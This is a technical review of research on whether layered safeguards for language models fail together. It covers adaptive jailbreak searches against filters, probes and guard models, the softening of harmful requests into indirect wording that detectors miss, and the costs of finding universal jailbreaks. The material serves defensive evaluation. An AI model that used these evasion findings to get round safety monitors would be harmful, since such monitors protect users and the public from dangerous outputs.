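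The ordering is plausible, but only the 0.46 has any basis in measurements of language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander call even that transfer only indicative, because the judges were scoring generated text rather than auditing. The 0.90 is an assumption, and the 0.05 is the top of the engineering range. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assign 0.70 to a different version of the same model. Yang's results for two Claude judges allow a rough check on the values for related models. The judges' φ of 0.43 converts to a β of about 0.46, well below both 0.70 and 0.90. This is one pair on one set of tests, but it suggests that using related models may raise β less than the table implies.

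The values at the other end may be too optimistic, because the model attributes all correlation to shared components. A reviewer that shares none would therefore miss faults independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this contradicts Eckhardt and Lee, in whose model hard inputs can make even systems with nothing in common fail together.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied voting instead of review. Three language models read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements on them, and the system kept every statement that a majority reported. Each model ran ten times on each of nine substances. For the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, made 30 in 70. The vote was wrong once in the 90 runs across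 all nine substances.

The reliability estimate used assumed values from 0 to 1, not measurements, for the share of failures with a common cause. As this share increased from 0 to 1, the upper estimate of the system's failure rate rose surprisingly little, from 6.1% to 7.1%, assuming that the voting mechanism itself never failed.

This result should not reassure anyone about correlated errors, because it follows largely from how the calculation defines the common cause. It defines shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failures, and the best model hardly ever fails, so few failures can be shared. The two weaker models can also outvote the best one when both are wrong. A mistake common to just those two is the most obvious danger for this system, but the calculation omits it by treating their remaining errors as independent. Reliability engineers have models in which one shock disables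 several parts but not all of them, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) uses some of these for maintenance planning.

The runs don't show how correlated the weaker models' failures are. If the models failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs. Gemini's errors all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others, so the lack of overlap could easily be chance. Tunctürk and colleagues put the probability of no overlap by chance at 4 in 7.

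### When an adversary chooses the inputs

All these formulas average over the inputs a system receives. Engineers can often treat the inputs to a radar or a reactor as random, but an attacker chooses the inputs to a system under attack. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) asked how much of the theory applies to computer security, using two network intrusion detection systems as an example.

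They disagree with security engineers who think probability doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. Even if the attacker knows what is coming, the defender has to reason under uncertainty. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the chance that both detectors miss the next attack is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. This still holds for any given mix of attacks, but attackers control the mix.

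In the example with two similar detectors, 10% of harmful requests were hard and the joint miss rate was 8.3%. If attackers learn which requests are hard and send only those, the joint miss rate rises to 83%, even though the detectors have not changed. Detectors with different weaknesses resist this better, because a request that is hard for only one of them gets past both less than 1% of the time.

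Even a tiny overlap can undo that advantage. If one harmful request in a thousand is hard for both detectors, the average joint miss rate rises only from 0.19% to 0.27%, and a test on a random sample would probably not reveal the increase. But an attacker who finds that kind of request gets past both detectors 83% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that each input is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Attackers break this assumption because they remember what worked. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders discover a security hole, they may exploit it intensively until the defender closes it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs failed together on 323 inputs in a million, so a random input would seldom make both fail. But an enemy who could choose the radar echoes that the programs took as input would need to find only one of the 323, and could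 then use it repeatedly.

A value of φ or β measured on ordinary traffic, or on a fixed set of attacks, therefore doesn't predict how a system will perform once attackers adapt to it. The calculation also leaves out the attacker's effort, which depends on the kind of redundancy. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the thirteen root servers of the internet's naming system. An intruder must do about thirteen times the work to break into all of them if each has its own well-chosen password, but if they share a software flaw, finding it once is nearly enough to break into them all.

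Whatever kind of attack attackers choose, the joint miss rate can't be higher than the better detector's miss rate on that kind. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack and choosing ones that are strong where the others are weak. They call this tailored diversity, as opposed to keeping the detectors apart and hoping that their weaknesses differ.

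Suppose attacks fall into two categories, and detector A misses 2% of the first and 40% of the second. It could be paired with a detector that has the same miss rates, or with one that misses 40% of the first category and 2% of the second. Within each category, the paired detectors' misses are independent.

| Partner for detector A | Both miss, with attacks split equally | Both miss, with all attacks in the second category |
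|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 8.0% | 16% |
| Opposite weakness | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Both partners miss 21% of an equal mix of the two categories, so an operator can't choose between them by overall miss rate. But with the complementary partner, attackers gain nothing by switching categories.

Attackers can still search within a category for requests that are hard for both detectors, so the 0.8% figure is reliable only against attackers who change nothing but the category. Finer categories help, but no list will contain every attack someone may invent. Attackers can also reword a request for each safeguard, and a correlation then describes failures on the same task rather than on the same input, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

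## Do layers fail together when an attacker adapts to them?

Researchers studied this problem on earlier neural networks, such as image classifiers, which small, deliberate changes to an image can fool. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. Two of the combinations used components chosen to work well together, and another used three independent defences. An attacker who adapted to the defences defeated all three combinations with only small changes to the input.

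Tests of language-model safeguards often leave out attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, 2025) criticises the usual practice of testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks, or against weak automated attacks that weren't designed with the defence in mind. A safeguard can pass such a test just because nobody has tried to get round it.

### Seven safeguards, attacked one at a time

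Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose study appeared in August 2026 and in a revised version that November, tested seven safeguards against attacks that adapt to each one:

- a likelihood filter, which flags passages of improbable text
- an anomaly test, which looks for unusual tokens in the request
- an early probe and a middle probe, two activation probes that read the protected model at different depths
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the request and the answer
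- a safety prompt, which adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse
- a voting layer, which has the model answer several slightly altered copies of the request, checks whether most of the answers are refusals, and returns one from the majority.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and then repeated the work on Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses much more readily. They used 100 harmful behaviours, each a task that a model should refuse. For every behaviour and safeguard, the attack searched for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and produce a harmful answer. They ran each search three times, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

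They also attacked the model with no safeguard and used the prompts from that run as starting points for attacking the safeguards. The attacks on the safeguards therefore included more search in total, so a safeguard that does nothing can look slightly worse than no safeguard.

An automated grader judged each answer five times, and the majority verdict decided whether the answer counted as harmful. The grader was a safety-trained model, and it refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 answers. A second grader found 167 of those 240 harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the first grader's refusals as failed attacks, they would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

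The attack succeeded in 74% of attempts against undefended Vicuna. Adding the likelihood filter, the anomaly test, either probe or the safety prompt made no detectable improvement, with success rates of 72% to 75%. The voting layer reduced the rate to 65%, and the guard model reduced it to 3%.

It is tempting to calculate a stack's protection from figures like these. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that this confuses three questions:

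- Can an attacker reach the same behaviours past each layer, using a different prompt for each?
- Do the layers fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker get past the assembled stack?

Attacking the layers separately can show whether each one fails, but not how often they fail together, because calculating the joint miss rate requires testing the same prompts on every layer. Even a correct joint miss rate for one set of prompts would not predict how often an attacker who targets the whole stack will succeed, because that attacker looks for new prompts that get past every layer at once.

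### Are the same behaviours reachable past each layer?

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the behaviours on which the two separate attacks succeeded. Among the fifteen pairs without the guard model, the failure correlation φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, averaging 0.585. Taken alone, these values suggest that the layers share a serious weakness. If two layers each let through 73% of attacks, both would fail on 53% of behaviours if their failures were independent, but on about 65% with a φ of 0.585.

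The undefended model provides the necessary baseline. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked it three times and compared the runs in the same way. The average φ between two runs was 0.620. Only five of the fifteen pairs exceeded that average, the highest by 0.026, while the three φ values that make up the average differed by as much as 0.094.

Differences in difficulty between behaviours are enough to make two runs agree, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 60 of the 100 behaviours, never succeeds on 12, and succeeds half the time on the other 28 (the numbers are invented). Each run would succeed on about 74 behaviours, and any two runs would both succeed on about 67. That gives a φ of 0.64, the same value that two safeguards that did nothing would produce.

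Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the association arises because some behaviours are harder to elicit than others. When they adjusted for how often the attack had elicited each behaviour from the undefended model, the average φ fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a statistical model in which these differences in difficulty are the only reason the safeguards' failures are related. It predicted an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

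The layers still do not fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong combined rate, whatever causes the correlations. But the correlations are not evidence that the safeguards' mechanisms share a flaw, because the attack produces equally high correlations when those mechanisms are absent.

The results also don't rule out a shared flaw. The typical 95% interval around a pair's φ was 0.343 wide, so a modest effect is still possible, and a safeguard that rarely intervenes provides little evidence about what it has in common with another. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same model. To test that explanation, they would have to change the model while keeping the safeguards fixed, which their design doesn't do.

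The two probes had the highest φ of any pair, as one might expect, since they read the same network and learned from the same examples. However, the early probe largely detected topics. Given one harmful and one harmless request from the same benchmark, it scored the harmful one higher 64% of the time (chance is 50%). It separated requests from two harmless collections better, at 87%. Some of the correlation between the probes may therefore have little to do with harm.

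Pairs that included the guard model had a φ between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are only weak evidence of diversity, because φ can't be high when two layers have such different failure rates.

### Do layers fail on the same prompt?

To answer this, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 800 final prompts from eight attacks. Seven of the attacks each targeted a different safeguard, and the eighth targeted the undefended model. The researchers ran every prompt through each safeguard and through the model alone.

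| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Prompts that got the undefended model's own answer | φ with the undefended model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 74% |
| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 74% |
| Anomaly test | 7 | 793 | 0.981 | 73% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 0.942 | 71% |
| Safety prompt | 0 | 3 | 0.645 | 71% |
| Voting layer | 0 | 0 | 0.440 | 57% |
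| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 0.071 | 1% |

Four of the seven layers returned the undefended model's own answer to nearly every prompt. Two of them, the likelihood filter and the early probe, never intervened, so they failed on the same prompts and the φ between them was 1.000. Without the undefended results, this correlation could be mistaken for evidence that the two methods have exactly the same blind spot.

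The middle probe still works reasonably well against ordinary misuse, blocking 89% of the unaltered harmful requests. But all 300 prompts that the attack had adapted to evade it scored below its threshold. A stricter threshold might have stopped some of them, so the correlations between such detectors depend on where the operator sets the thresholds as well as on how the detectors work.

The same caution applies to evidence that attacks transfer from one defence to another. With the guard model excluded, a prompt succeeded 72% of the time against the safeguard it was made for and 70% of the time against the others. Most of these defences left the model's behaviour unchanged, so an attack had little to adapt to. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that the attacks exploit something the defences have in common, which is how researchers usually interpret such a result.

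On Llama-2, the middle probe appeared to do much better, blocking 514 of the 800 prompts. But its φ with the undefended model was 0.965, because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly test blocked only 295 prompts, but many of them would otherwise have worked, so its φ with the undefended model fell to 0.520. A detector's block rate can badly overstate how much protection it adds when the model already refuses most of the same requests. Running the same prompts with the detector switched off is an easy way to correct for this.

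### What gets past the assembled stack?

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked whole stacks under the any-layer veto. For comparison, they predicted each stack's attack success rate by counting the behaviours on which the separate attacks on its members had all succeeded. The rates below are for Vicuna.

| Stack | Attack success rate | Predicted from separate attacks | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
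| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly test | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Middle probe and early probe | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and safety prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly test and voting layer | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. This is weak evidence against layering, because three of the pairs consist of layers that individually made no detectable difference, and the fourth adds one such layer to the voting layer. Such a layer adds nothing to a pair, whether or not its failures are correlated with the other layer's.

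The six-layer stack let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the voting layer alone. This improvement was much smaller than calculations would suggest. Multiplying the six layers' individual rates gives 14%, and the prediction from separate attacks, which accounts for overlap between the layers, was 47%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the remaining gap of ten percentage points to interactions between the layers, which tests of single layers can't reveal, but chance in the search may explain much of it. In the invented example above, each run succeeds on about 74 behaviours but two runs both succeed on only 67, so even a pair of useless layers would appear to stop an extra 7%. The measured gaps for the four pairs were between 7 and 9 percentage points. With six separate runs, the prediction counts a behaviour only if the attack succeeds all six times, whereas an attack on the assembled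 stack has to succeed only once.

Either way, the prediction makes the stack look safer than it is. All five stacks without the guard model let through more attacks than the separate results for their layers predicted, by margins too large to be sampling error alone. Other researchers have also defeated pipelines of safeguards stage by stage, so good results for each stage don't guarantee that the whole pipeline will hold.

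With the guard model included, the stack let through 7 of 300 attacks, and the guard model alone let through 9. That difference is far too small to show that the other six layers helped, but they did add many false refusals.

### How much depends on the attacker?

So far, only the guard model looks worth having. To check whether this depended on the attack method, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the single-layer tests with a different kind of attack that also adapts to each safeguard. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the main attack.

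The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna. The fixed attack in the second column did not adapt to any safeguard. In the last column, an attempt counts as successful if either adaptive attack succeeded. Those rates are calculated from the overlaps that Alotaibi and Ahmed report.

| Safeguard | Unaltered requests | Fixed attack | Main adaptive attack | Alternative adaptive attack | Either adaptive attack |
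|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% | 75% |
| Anomaly test | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% | 77% |
| Early probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% | 78% |
| Middle probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% | 76% |
| Safety prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Voting layer | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The most effective layer depends on the attack. The likelihood filter stopped the fixed attack completely but was useless against both adaptive ones. The safety prompt made no difference to the main attack but let through the fewest alternative attacks. The guard model let through 3% of the main attacks and 19% of the alternative ones. A larger budget can't explain that increase, since the alternative attack tried one-thirtieth as many prompts.

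Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of the alternative attacks failed against the guard model. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard model made hardly any difference against that one attack.

The guard model is still useful because it takes away the main attack, which an attacker would choose against an unprotected model. An attacker with both attacks available succeeds on 76% of attempts against the undefended model and 21% against the guard model. The safety prompt doesn't provide this benefit. It reduced the alternative attack's success, but the main attack still reached nearly all of the same behaviours.

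The full stack's 2% figure comes from the main attack. Nearly all of the stack's protection against that attack came from the guard model, so 2% is probably too low for an attacker with several methods. The safety prompt might stop some of the alternative attacks that get past the guard model, which would be a gain from layering, but the single-layer results can't show how many.

With the alternative attack, pairs of safeguards again agreed about as much as two runs against the undefended model. Those two runs had an average φ of 0.296, and only one of the fifteen pairs without the guard model exceeded that level, by 0.030. The correlations were lower throughout than with the earlier attack, and difficulty accounted for less of the association, 48% instead of 71%.

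Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement of diversity is specific to the combination of stack, attacker and protected model tested. In their study, changing the attacker altered both the size of the correlations and the ranking of the layers.

### The second model and the limits of the evidence

The attack succeeded on only 15% of attempts against undefended Llama-2, and several measurements became too unstable to use. The three comparisons between undefended runs gave φ values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, only the 0.504 was available, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. This seemed to confirm the result for Vicuna, but it no longer did after the third run. With so few successes, φ can change a great deal when a handful of behaviours succeed in one run and fail in the next.

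Some findings carried over to Llama-2. The six layers without the guard model let through 6.3% of attacks, more than the 1.3% predicted from attacks on each layer separately and the 5.3% that the best of the six let through alone. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, while the guard model alone let through 1.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed take the zero to mean that the search found no successful attack within its budget, not that none exists.

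With the voting layer in place, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded half the time, compared with 15% on the undefended model. Most of this increase came from better prompts, since those the search found while attacking the voting layer also worked 42% of the time on the undefended model. The 15% figure was too low because the attack on that model had not found the best prompts. On the same prompts, attacks succeeded 53% of the time against the voting layer, so the layer may have made matters slightly worse, but the difference could be chance. On Vicuna, the same kind of comparison showed that the voting layer helped.

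The answers were also hard to judge. One of the two authors checked 618 of them without knowing the grader's verdict, mostly answers on which the grader had been inconsistent or had refused to decide. The author judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Using the author's labels would raise the attack success rates by up to 6 percentage points and leave none of the fifteen pairs above the undefended level. The large differences remain despite this disagreement, although a second human judge would have made the check more convincing.

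Alotaibi and Ahmed's numbers are poor estimates for a current commercial system. Both protected models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, and every attack was a single request with no prior conversation. The study used one set of harmful behaviours and ran the test with shared prompts only once. The lesson about controls applies more readily to other systems, because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others whatever the attack.

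Correlated failure can be measured only where safeguards fail reasonably often, and using a newer model would not change that. The guard model on Llama-2 stopped so many attacks that three estimates of how consistently it failed from one run to the next were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. This method therefore gives the least information about overlap between strong layers, which is what operators most want to know about.

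### What do newer models add?

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, also found in trial runs that attacks on the most advanced proprietary models almost never succeeded, so they worked with weaker ones. They compared 19 attacks and 15 defences, and recommended three combinations of defences. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small recent models, those combinations reduced the attack success rate by 85% to 100%.

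This looks like a much better result for layering than Alotaibi and Ahmed's. The main difference is probably the attacker. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at specific defences. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the likelihood filter stopped every fixed attack but no adapted ones, so Luo and Han's reduction of 85% or more against existing attacks could shrink considerably if attackers adapted. Their result is still useful evidence about people who copy a known attack and give up if it fails.

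Even with these attacks, extra layers of the same kind had diminishing returns. On two older models, Llama Guard as an output check cut attack success by 67% and WildGuard by 71%. If their misses had been independent, using both would have cut it by about 90%, but the actual reduction was 84%. Adding two more guard models raised the reduction only to 88%. These figures are averages over several attacks, so the 90% estimate is rough.

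Yang tested checks on the actions of AI agents, without an adapting attacker, and tried to separate the effect of difficult cases from that of flaws shared by language-model judges. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other checks Yang used to measure it and whether sending an action to a human reviewer counted as a miss. Yang also tested whether disguised commands exposed a shared weakness by fooling two judges at once. They did so less often than other commands, although the narrower version of this test had at most three joint misses among disguised commands. Like Alotaibi and Ahmed, Yang concludes that the data can't establish a shared mechanism.

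Yang's results also qualify the success of combining fixed rules with a judge. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the test collections but 53% in a third, even without an attacker, because it covered cloud services and other areas that the rules were not written for. On a further collection from another team, every check missed most of the harmful actions, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between the level expected if they were independent and the maximum possible. Most of this overlap was associated with the difficulty of the cases. Two methods that fail separately on moderately hard cases may still fail together on very hard ones.

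For the largest commercial systems, the available evidence covers whole stacks of safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading systems, using an automated toolkit to run several hundred thousand prompts. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as chemical weapons.

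FAR.AI broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defences.

The same attacks produced very different results across these systems, which is encouraging for layering but doesn't show that layering caused the difference. The systems differ in their safety training and in the quality of each safeguard, and FAR.AI did not switch layers off one by one. A single excellent layer could in principle account for a good result, as the guard model did against the main attack on Vicuna. The cost estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some of the models, expertise in attacking increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

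## Do classifiers miss the same requests that a safety-trained model answers?

A detector adds protection only when it flags a harmful request that the model would have answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for Llama-2 showed that a detector can have a high block rate and still rarely do this.

Researchers usually report a detector's *recall*, which is the share of harmful requests in a benchmark that it flags. If the model answers a share *a* of the benchmark, then

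recall on the whole benchmark = *a* × recall on answered requests + (1 − *a*) × recall on refused requests

Only a detector's recall on the requests the model answers affects how much harm gets through, but those requests contribute little to overall recall when the model refuses most of the benchmark. For example, if the model answers 9% of the requests, a detector that flags every refused request and none of the answered ones would have 91% recall but would stop no harmful answers.

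Counting a system's refusals can mislead in a similar way. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted a guard model's refusals separately from those of the model behind it. In one test, the harmful requests were in a form that a text-only guard couldn't read. The guard blocked none of the 100 requests, but the model refused 91. With a guard that could read the requests, the system refused all 100, and the guard blocked 99 of them. The totals make the two guards look about equally good. Even the guard's separate count includes requests that the model would have refused if they had reached it.

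### The same requests in softer wording

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, first tested the protected model without any detector, on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which differed in how openly they stated the same aim. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two people reviewed 100 of these sets. One judged that the versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other judged that they did in all of them. The reviewers usually identified the indirect version correctly but often disagreed with the intended order of the other two, so the contrast between the indirect version and the other two is the most reliable.

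Karne sent every version to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, eight times, and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form.

A softened request might be mild enough to deserve an answer. To test this, Karne graded the answers against the original request instead of the softened version. Two automated graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, and two people who checked a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful. Only 14 of the 647 requests were originally indirect, so these benchmarks include few of the kind of request that Gemma was most likely to answer.

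Karne then tested seven detectors on the same requests. Four were guard models that read only the text. The other three used Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each token) and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests from WildChat.

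| Detector | Recall on all blunt requests | Recall on indirect requests that Gemma refused | Recall on indirect requests that Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
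| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |

An operator choosing a classifier by its recall on blunt requests would rank gpt-oss-safeguard last, but it missed the fewest of the 344 requests that matter most. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt requests but missed 93% of those 344 requests.

The rates for indirect requests also imply a failure correlation φ between Gemma and each detector, counting an answer as Gemma's failure. It runs from about 0.08 to 0.31 for the guard models and from about 0.42 to 0.49 for the three detectors that use Gemma's own activations. Detectors that depend on the protected model's activations therefore shared more of its failures than separate models did. (The 0.31 belongs to Llama Guard 3 and understates the overlap, since φ could not exceed about 0.43 with such unequal failure rates.)

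Answered and refused requests may differ in severity as well as wording. Gemma may answer the milder kinds of request, and detectors may flag the more serious kinds, so Karne compared the two groups within eight categories of harm. The four guard models together had higher recall on refused requests in every category, although a few individual guards had higher recall on answered requests in some categories.

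The pattern also held with Qwen3-32B as the protected model. That model answered 482 of the indirect requests, and the guard models missed between 195 and 422 of the 470 that it answered only in softer wording. For gpt-oss-safeguard, however, the difference between answered and refused indirect requests is small enough to be chance with either protected model. Its scores are also so close to the maximum that numerical noise can change some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

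### Stacking detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

Combining the detectors should help if they missed different requests. Karne tested all 21 pairs under the any-layer veto. The best pair was WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Arrangement | Ordinary requests flagged | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, with a looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
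| Best pair, each detector at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best pair, with stricter thresholds | 1% | 163 |
| Best pair, averaging the two scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven detectors, with stricter thresholds | 1% | 184 |

With both detectors at their original thresholds, adding WildGuard to gpt-oss-safeguard reduces the misses from 153 to 108. But the pair also flags nearly twice as many ordinary requests, and loosening gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to flag that many gives most of the same improvement. When Karne limited every arrangement to flagging 1% of ordinary requests in total, no pair under the any-layer veto did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The best pair missed 163 (95% interval 145 to 180), which is not clearly worse than gpt-oss-safeguard's 153.

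This happens because the detectors mostly raise false alarms on different requests. At their original thresholds, they together flag 1.8% of ordinary requests, close to the 2% they would flag if no false alarms coincided. To bring the total to 1%, each detector can flag little more than 0.5%, and the stricter thresholds make both miss more. At 0.5%, WildGuard misses 221 of the 344 instead of 177, and gpt-oss-safeguard misses 238 instead of about 160.

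Correlation between the misses contributes to this result but isn't the main reason for it. Karne calculated that if the misses were independent, the pair would miss 149 requests at the stricter thresholds, barely fewer than the 153 missed by the best detector alone. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than expected under independence, but the largest excess was 23 requests (203 instead of 180). Correlation matters more at the original thresholds, where the best pair missed 108 requests together, compared with the 79 expected under independence.

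Adding more detectors further shrinks each one's share of the permitted false alarms. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, even WildGuard misses 298 of the 344, and Qwen3Guard misses all of them. The seven detectors can use somewhat looser thresholds than an equal split would allow, because some of their false alarms overlap, but together they still did worse than the best one alone.

Unlike the veto, averaging can flag a request that both detectors score as moderately suspicious even if neither would flag it alone. With averaging, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard were the only pair to beat the best single detector. Every pair that included Llama Guard 3 did worse with averaging than with the veto, because its poor scores diluted the other detector's better ones.

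These results don't show that stacking is useless under a fixed limit on false alarms. Karne set both detectors in a pair to flag the same share of ordinary requests. An operator could instead give most of the permitted false alarms to the better detector. The best division does at least as well as the better detector alone, because the operator could give that detector the whole allowance. Karne shows that an equal division wastes much of the allowance on weaker detectors. An operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1.8% instead of 1% also gets real protection from the pair, but only slightly more than from one detector with a looser threshold.

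### Directness as a shared cause

Karne's explanation is that the model and the detectors all treat direct wording as a sign of harm. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, indirect wording would then make a request difficult for every layer.

Karne used the average difference between Gemma's activations on harmful and harmless requests as a scale of apparent harmfulness, with one unit equal to the standard deviation among ordinary requests. The 344 requests scored 3.8 units lower in the wording that Gemma answered than in their blunt form. Indirect requests that Gemma answered averaged 1.2, and those it refused averaged 3.1. Latent Guard uses the same scale with a threshold of 2.1, so it misses many of the requests that Gemma answers. Scores inside Qwen3Guard also fell as the wording softened.

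Karne then ran a steering experiment on Qwen3Guard. The average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests gives a direction for directness. Karne calculated this direction from half of the requests and added it to the guard's activations on the other half, using only indirect requests that Gemma had answered and leaving their text unchanged. A full step is the average distance between an indirect request and its blunt version.

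| Direction added to the activations | Flagged after a fifth of a step | After half a step | After a full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Directness, with the harmfulness direction removed | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Directness, calculated from harmless requests only | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction | 28% | 28% | 26% |

Without steering, the guard flagged 26% of these requests. The direction calculated from harmless requests is the most informative comparison, because it cannot reflect harmful content in the examples behind it. Steering a full step along this direction still made the guard flag nearly everything.

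This shows that a change associated with direct wording is enough to alter the guard's verdict, but not that directness alone caused the original misses. Removing one harmfulness direction may leave other information about harm in the activations, as Karne acknowledges, and the experiment covered only one guard and one kind of intervention. The indirect versions were also longer and often framed differently, so "directness" may combine several features. If people who ask indirectly more often have harmless reasons, wording is useful evidence, even though it fails on requests like these.

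*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) tested six guard models on six benchmarks and found signs that they rely on words associated with harmful or safe examples in their training data. Reducing the influence of harm-associated words on WildGuard raised the share of its flags that were correct from 69% to 75% but lowered its recall from 94% to 86%, so those words also help it catch harmful requests. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for linear probes, whose chance of scoring a harmful request above a harmless one fell from 100% to below 10% when the cue words were removed. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that safety datasets overuse such cues, so a high benchmark score may partly measure a reaction to vocabulary.

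Some probes may miss requests for a different reason. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 ways of classifying requests from activations across 15 open models. They took the activations either at the end of the user's request or just before the reply. To tell whether the classifiers detected harm or predicted refusal, they used requests that some models refused and others answered, and checked whether the scores followed each model's decision.

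Scores from activations at the end of the request mostly did not follow the model's decision to refuse, which is compatible with Karne's explanation. But when the probes and the model flagged the same number of harmless requests, the probes did not catch more of the harmful ones than the model refused. Latent Guard did better with activations from just before the reply, catching 44% of harmful requests while the models refused 32%. However, its scores there largely tracked whether the model refused. It caught 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and only 18% of those that the model answered. A probe of this kind can't reliably check the model, because whatever leads the model to answer also lowers the probe's score.

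The 18% figure needs caution because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which counted many evasive replies as answers. In an audit of 135 supposed answers, only 13 gave harmful help, so many of the apparent misses may have been harmless. They also tested only simple probes. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, found that a probe and a separate classifier complemented each other.

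### Do output checks have the same problem?

All seven of Karne's detectors checked only the request. A guard model placed after the protected model also receives the answer, which may be plainly harmful even if the request was mildly worded. Karne's results therefore don't show that such a guard model would miss the same cases.

Output checks can nevertheless share failures with each other. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed about 11% of the 267, so it should have missed about 3 of those 30 if its errors were independent of Jev's. It missed 15, and WildGuard missed 16. For either guard paired with Jev, φ is about 0.45, close to the 0.43 for Yang's two Claude judges.

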